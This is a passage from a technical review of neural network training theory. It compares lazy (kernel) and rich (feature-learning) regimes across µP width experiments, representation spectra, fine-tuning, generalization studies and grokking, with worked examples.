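The infinite-width limit of µP, in which features keep changing during training, may describe practical networks better than the fixed-kernel limit does. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training µP networks of many widths from scratch. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network of this complexity, so they checked whether the results converged as width increased and used the widest network to approximate the limit.

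In most of their experiments, each example appeared only once or a few times. The width at which training curves nearly coincided depended on the task:

| Task | Type of network | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, one pass | Residual network | About 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes | Residual network | About 512 |
| Wikipedia text, one pass | Transformer | About 4,000 |

These widths are realistic, since GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288. Besides agreeing on average loss, wide networks gave nearly the same outputs for individual test examples, and the similarity tables of their hidden layers were alike. In transformers, the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, also converged.

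On ImageNet and text, networks of different widths agreed early in training and then diverged, starting with the narrowest. Part of the difference came from the random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes that part. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks also had a systematic disadvantage. Reusing data increased the differences between widths. When trained many times on the same 200,000 images, even very wide networks did not converge to the same training loss, although their test results did converge.

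Wide networks therefore learn similar features when the scaling is right, and a theory of the µP limit could describe a substantial part of pretraining. But convergence between finite networks is indirect evidence about that limit, and the experiments do not show which features the networks share. Late in training on a difficult task, the limit may describe only networks wider than any now in use.

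### The spectrum of hidden representations

Another way to tell rich from lazy training is to look at how a hidden layer's activity is spread over different directions. In language models, image models and the visual cortex of mice, the variance along the k-th strongest direction often falls as a power of k. The variance of the inputs often falls this way too, so a power law in a hidden layer may come from the data alone.

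*Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves the case of a wide linear network with one hidden layer, where the two sources can be separated. The variance of the inputs along direction k is proportional to k^(−α), and the squared strength of the target along it is proportional to k^(−β). At the start, the hidden layer inherits the exponent α from the inputs.

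Early in training, the hidden weights for direction k grow in proportion to the input variance times the target's strength, which scales as k^(−α−β/2). Learning adds variance to the hidden layer equal to the input variance times the square of this growth, so the added variance decays with k with exponent 3α + β. Once a direction is learned, its weights no longer depend on how quickly they grew. The exponent then falls to α + β if mainly the first layer has changed, or to α + β/2 if both layers have.

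With α = β = 1, doubling k halves the variance at the start, divides it by 16 during early learning, and divides it by 4 or about 2.8 at the end. These changes affect only a limited range of strong directions. In the lazy regime, the exponent stays near α. Nakamuta and Teramae saw the exponent change similarly, from α to α + β, in nonlinear networks trained on synthetic data.

The spectrum could therefore be used to test for feature learning without gradients or kernel regression. On a real network, a researcher would have to compare the hidden layer's spectrum before and after training, because the inputs alone could produce the final exponent. Nakamuta and Teramae have not yet tested the predictions on natural data or large models, and their theory assumes that the inputs and the target vary along the same directions.

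### Fine-tuning language models

The best current evidence for near-kernel behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on a narrower task. In 2023, Malladi and co-authors studied fine-tuning on 14 language tasks with small training sets, phrasing each task as filling in a missing word. For example, the model might classify a film review by predicting whether "great" or "terrible" completes a sentence about the film. With such prompts, fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression with the pretrained model's NTK.

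The lazy-training criterion of Chizat and colleagues helps explain why, because a model can also meet it by starting close to the right answer. In the earlier model with output w² − 1, fitting a label of 1 increased the slope by 41%, but fitting a label of 0.02 increases it by only 1%. A suitable prompt has a similar effect because it turns the new task into one the pretrained model can nearly do already. Malladi and co-authors include a condition of this kind in their theory.

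Ren and Sutherland used a related description in 2025 to study how fine-tuning on one example changes a language model's answers to others. For a single small step, the change in the probability of an answer depends on the NTK between the two examples and on the error in the current prediction. They assume only that the relative influence of different examples stays fairly stable, which is a weaker condition than a constant kernel. They used this approach to explain why training a model to avoid a bad answer can also make good answers less likely.

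The kernel that works in fine-tuning comes from pretraining. The random kernel at the beginning of pretraining contains nothing about language, so these results don't support the claim that language models are fixed-kernel methods from the start. In the smaller-scale image experiments, linearized training likewise did badly from a random start but well once the network had trained for long enough.

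Fine-tuning can also leave the kernel regime. A poorly suited prompt makes the starting error larger, and the weights can move further when training is long or the learning rate is high. The evidence from small tasks with good prompts therefore may not apply to the long fine-tuning runs that developers use to teach models new skills.

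## Whether changing features explains better prediction

Kernels taken from trained networks often predict much better than the kernels those networks started with. It is tempting to conclude that a network generalizes well because its features changed. That conclusion rests on three premises:

- Training changed the network's features in response to the labels.
- The network predicts better than it would have with fixed features and the same examples.
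- The new features caused the improvement, and not some other difference between the two ways of training.

Researchers can easily check that features changed. Showing that prediction improved is harder because it requires a well-tuned baseline, and for some networks prediction does not improve. Showing that the change in features caused the improvement is hardest, because switching from lazy to rich training usually changes other things too. For instance, the lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues also fitted their training data poorly.

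### Learning to tell same from different

All three premises hold in one simple experiment. Tong and Pehlevan (2025, *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*) trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify whether two lists of d numbers are identical. The training pairs use only L distinct lists, called symbols, and the test pairs use new ones, so memorizing the training symbols doesn't help on the test pairs. The runs differ in a constant that controls the richness of training, from nearly lazy to µP.

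Four neurons are enough to solve the task. If s and t are the sums of the two lists, they can compute

f = |s + t| − ρ|s − t|.

For identical lists the second term is zero, so f is positive. For different lists the second term usually outweighs the first if ρ is large, which makes f negative. The network correctly classifies half of the pairs of different lists with ρ = 1, and 94% of them with ρ = 10.

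Rich networks found a similar solution. Neurons with positive output weights weighted the two lists in the same way, and those with negative output weights weighted them in opposite ways. An approximate theory predicts a test accuracy of 91% with three symbols and 97% with five, for any d, and the simulations agreed closely.

The weights of lazy networks showed no such structure, and these networks needed more symbols as d grew. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the test error of lazy networks falls at least as fast as exp(−L/d²), up to constants. By this estimate, lists of 64 numbers could require about 4,000 symbols. The simulations were consistent with growth in proportion to d², but the bound does not prove that lazy networks need that many symbols.

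This is good causal evidence because the architecture and task stayed the same and the learned weights explain the result. Opposite weights cancel for any two identical lists, including lists the network has never seen. In a related experiment, *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, and held out part of the input space. Rich networks gave correct answers in the held-out region, but lazy ones did not.

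Tong and Pehlevan also used images. Richer networks needed fewer training examples to match random bit patterns, and to match shapes that could be rotated. In the hardest test, the network had to determine whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class, using classes absent from training. Richer networks generally did better here too, but the richest network, which had the most feature learning, did worst, possibly because it overfitted.

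### When lazy networks predict better

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that lazy training often gives better predictions on images. They subtracted each network's starting output and multiplied the rest by a constant, which they varied over 11 orders of magnitude. Each task had 10,000 training images, with the original classes merged into two groups:

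| Network | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Handwritten letters | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Clothes | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Digits reduced to their 10 main components | Rich, slightly |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Rich |
| Convolutional | Clothes | Unclear |

Every network fitted its training data, so a poor fit doesn't explain the lazy advantage on clothes. Random variation between starting weights doesn't explain it either, because the advantage remained when Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks. They also found that kernel regression with a trained network's final NTK gave essentially the same error as the network itself. That error was higher than the initial kernel's, so training had made the kernel worse.

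For convolutional networks, the advantage of rich training can grow with the amount of data. Geiger and colleagues cite a later experiment on handwritten digits in which test error fell as n^(−1/2) with rich training and n^(−1/3) with lazy training, where n is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore took four times as much data with rich training and eight times as much with lazy training.

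Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) propose an explanation for the fully connected results in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. With weight decay or small starting weights, rich training tends to produce a sparse solution, with at most about as many distinct active neurons as training examples. The output of a ReLU neuron has a crease where it switches from zero to rising, so a function built from few neurons has sharp creases. Kernel regression in effect averages over infinitely many neurons, which gives a smoother function.

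Petrini and colleagues calculate the cost of this for random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions. A number ν measures how smooth the target is, with larger values for smoother functions. For networks with one hidden layer, test error falls as n^(−β), with

β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the NTK and β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for rich training.

With d = 11 and ν = 5, both exponents are 1. If ν is 11 or more, they are 2.2 for the NTK and 1.3 for rich training, so reducing the error tenfold takes 2.8 times as much data with the NTK and 5.9 times as much with rich training. These formulas come from asymptotic arguments rather than a complete proof, but simulations support them.

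Smooth predictions plausibly suit images, because slightly stretching or bending a photograph rarely changes what it shows. Petrini and colleagues found that such deformations changed the predictions of lazy fully connected networks less than those of rich ones. Sparse features help when the target depends on a single direction, as x₁³ − 3x₁ does, but they hurt prediction when the target varies gently in every direction. The theory does not cover convolutional networks, so it cannot explain why those networks benefit from rich training.

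### The strength and quality of features

Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the features change, from the quality of the features. They measure quality with their feature learning gap, and argue that most definitions of feature learning capture only strength.

One test of a quality measure compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. A large network can memorize shuffled labels, but this doesn't help it predict the labels of new examples. A good measure should therefore give different results for the two groups.

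The change in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) did not reliably distinguish training on real labels from training on shuffled labels. It failed to do so for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a fully connected network learning a staircase target with 30 input coordinates, the NTK changed more with real labels once there were about 3,000 training examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but had little effect on test error.

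A measure based on the last hidden layer also failed. Göring and colleagues split this layer's kernel into its eigenfunctions and counted how many they needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output. A small number means the output depends mostly on a few features, but this can also be true of a network that memorizes random labels.

They also tried a measure from research on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The measure estimates how far each feature has a dimension to itself. With 20,000 examples, the results differed between real and shuffled labels in the first layer but not in deeper layers. They also depended heavily on the scale of the output.

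The last-layer measure became much more useful when Göring and colleagues counted the eigenfunctions needed to reproduce the target instead of the network's output. It then closely tracked test error on the staircase task. A network can always build features that reproduce its own mistakes, but those features won't reproduce the target. But this version requires knowing the target, so it cannot predict how well a network will do on a new problem.

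The shuffled-label experiments show that strong feature learning is not sufficient for good prediction, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. On the staircase target, the trained network's error fell orders of magnitude below its NTK's with more than about 1,000 examples. But on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its NTK improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 images.

### Measuring the geometry of features

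A single scale from lazy to rich also hides differences in what networks learn. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, instead describe how a layer arranges its inputs. The images of one class form a cloud of points in activation space, and classification is easier when the clouds are well separated.

Their main measure, manifold capacity, comes from neuroscience. To estimate it, they divide the classes into two groups at random, project the clouds onto a few random dimensions and check whether a flat boundary can separate the groups. Capacity is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed. If ten classes need 20 dimensions, it is 0.5. It also has an approximate formula,

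capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the radius of a typical cloud relative to its centre's distance from the origin, and D is the number of directions in which the cloud effectively varies.

Networks can increase capacity by changing the radius R, the dimension D, or both. With R = 1 and D = 10, capacity is 0.2. Reducing R to 0.5 raises it to 0.5. Capacity also rises, to 0.29, if D falls to 5 while R grows to 1.5. In experiments with two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both the radius and the dimension. Very rich training reduced the dimension further, but the radius grew again.

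The amount that features change can also be a poor guide to the final result. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on decision tasks from neuroscience. Networks whose starting weights had low rank changed more than the others because they began with worse features and lower capacity, but all the networks finished with about the same capacity.

Features that suit one task may suit another badly. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then froze them and fitted a new output layer to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Moderately rich training improved accuracy on the new classes, but very rich training reduced it drastically, even as accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving. With very rich training, the clouds of feature vectors for the new classes grew wider in VGG-11 and varied in more directions in ResNet-18.

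Capacity comes closer than kernel change to measuring quality, because the researchers compute it from labelled test images. For the same reason, it partly restates how easy the classes are to separate. The radius and dimension are more informative because they describe how the network made the classes separable, but so far they have only been correlated with success on new classes.

### A case with an exact answer

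Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate exactly when changed features improve prediction in a simple case. They train an infinitely wide deep linear network with mean-field scaling for one step of gradient descent, then compare kernel regression using a hidden layer's similarities before and after the step.

Before the step, every layer has the same table of similarities K as the inputs. Afterwards, the table for layer ℓ is

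K + (η²d_ℓ/n²) K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6,

where η is the learning rate, n is the number of examples and y lists the labels. The factor d_ℓ is 1 in the first layer, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth, so one step changes deeper layers much more.

The new term depends on the labels, but it affects the predictions only by multiplying them all by a constant of at least 1. Suppose the training set has one example, with label 1 and similarity 1 to itself, and the penalty on large coefficients is 1. Kernel regression predicts 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for that example. If the step doubles the similarity, the prediction becomes 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. Without the penalty, both kernels predict 1. The new features can only reverse some of the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

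Reversing the penalty's shrinkage is useful if the inputs vary most along a direction that matters for the target. In Bhandarkar and Hanin's model, the inputs have variance 1 + γ in one special direction and variance 1 in every other direction. ρ measures how well the special direction aligns with the target, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The penalty shrinks the predictor less along the special direction than along the many weak ones, which contain mostly noise. Scaling up the predictions then restores the signal while the noise stays relatively small.

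Let ψ be the number of examples divided by the number of input coordinates, with ψ below 1. For large data sets with many coordinates, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the one-step features beat the original ones, even with the best penalty for each, if

(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

The lower limit ensures that the signal is strong enough to be worth amplifying, and the upper limit ensures that some penalty is useful. For ψ = 0.2, the limits are:

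| Extra variance γ | Lower limit on ρ²/σ² | Upper limit on ρ²/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Their phase diagram shows which features give the lower error for each combination of γ and the signal-to-noise ratio ρ²/σ², with ψ = 0.2 and σ² = 1. The learned features give the lower error when both γ and the ratio are large enough. One example, with γ = 10 and a ratio of 0.25, lies inside the window where this is proven. Two others lie below the window, one with γ = 0.25 and a ratio of 1 and the other with γ = 20 and a ratio of 0.0049. There, the original features are better for small penalties. Learned features may also be better outside the window, because being inside it is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one.

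If γ or ρ is zero and the labels are noisy, the best predictor always uses the original kernel, with a penalty of σ². Training still changes the features in response to the labels, but the change cannot improve on that predictor.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier nonlinear examples, in which extra variance along a relevant direction narrowed the gap between the fixed kernel and the network. In those examples, the network's advantage came from finding a direction that the kernel could not single out, whereas a linear network after one step can only rescale its predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin note that Ba and co-authors found a benefit from one step in nonlinear two-layer networks even when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The new result is therefore weak evidence about nonlinear networks, or about training beyond the first step.

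### Grokking as a test case

In grokking, test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data, so a better fit cannot explain the jump. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first fits the data by kernel regression with its initial features and learns better features later. They expect grokking when the top eigenvectors of the initial NTK align poorly with the labels, training starts in the lazy regime, and there is enough data for the network to generalize eventually but not so much that test loss falls together with training loss.

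The earlier diagonal network can illustrate the process. Suppose its only training example is x = (1, 2) with label 2, and the true target is x₂, which has coefficients (0, 1). With starting weights of 1, gradient descent first fits the example with coefficients (0.39, 0.80). The average squared error on new inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1 is then 0.19. Under slight weight decay, the coefficients then drift towards the exact fit with the smallest weights, which is (0, 1). Test error falls almost to zero while the training example stays fitted.

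*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses these two phases as fast convergence to the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards the rich one. It describes earlier findings that the transition comes later and is less sharp without weight decay.

Experiments that change the starting conditions are better evidence than timing alone. According to *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), Kumar and colleagues showed in several settings that the delay disappears if the network starts outside the lazy regime. Ways to do this include smaller starting weights, a smaller output scale and larger labels. But some of these changes also alter the size of the weights, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the causal link between weight size and grokking remains unclear.

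Grokking can also happen without a neural network. In 2024, Mallinar and co-authors trained recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic. These machines alternate between kernel regression and reweighting the input directions. The kernel fitted the training data exactly in every round, but test accuracy started close to zero and then rose quickly to 100%.

The matrix that weights the input directions gradually developed blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. This pattern suits modular arithmetic, and Mallinar and co-authors also found it in trained neural networks. When they transformed the inputs with random matrices of this form, an ordinary fixed kernel also generalized.

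Kumar and colleagues show how a lazy start can delay useful feature learning in a network. Mallinar and co-authors show that grokking requires neither a neural network nor training by gradient descent. The two accounts are compatible, because the recursive feature machine that Mallinar and co-authors use also begins with kernel regression on a poorly suited kernel. Their experiment gives clearer evidence that features caused the improvement, since the fit to the training data never changed and the same kind of features helped another method. But such a test is unusually easy to run on modular arithmetic, because the structure of the task is known.

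A late change in features can also make predictions worse. Lyu and co-authors call this "misgrokking", and Göring and colleagues cite it as further evidence that changes in the NTK need not improve generalization. Suppose the true coefficients in the diagonal network are (0.4, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The first fit is then almost perfect, and the later drift to (0, 1) raises the test error to 0.2. Training is identical for both targets because both give the training example (1, 2) the label 2, yet the same change in features removes nearly all the error when the true coefficients are (0, 1).
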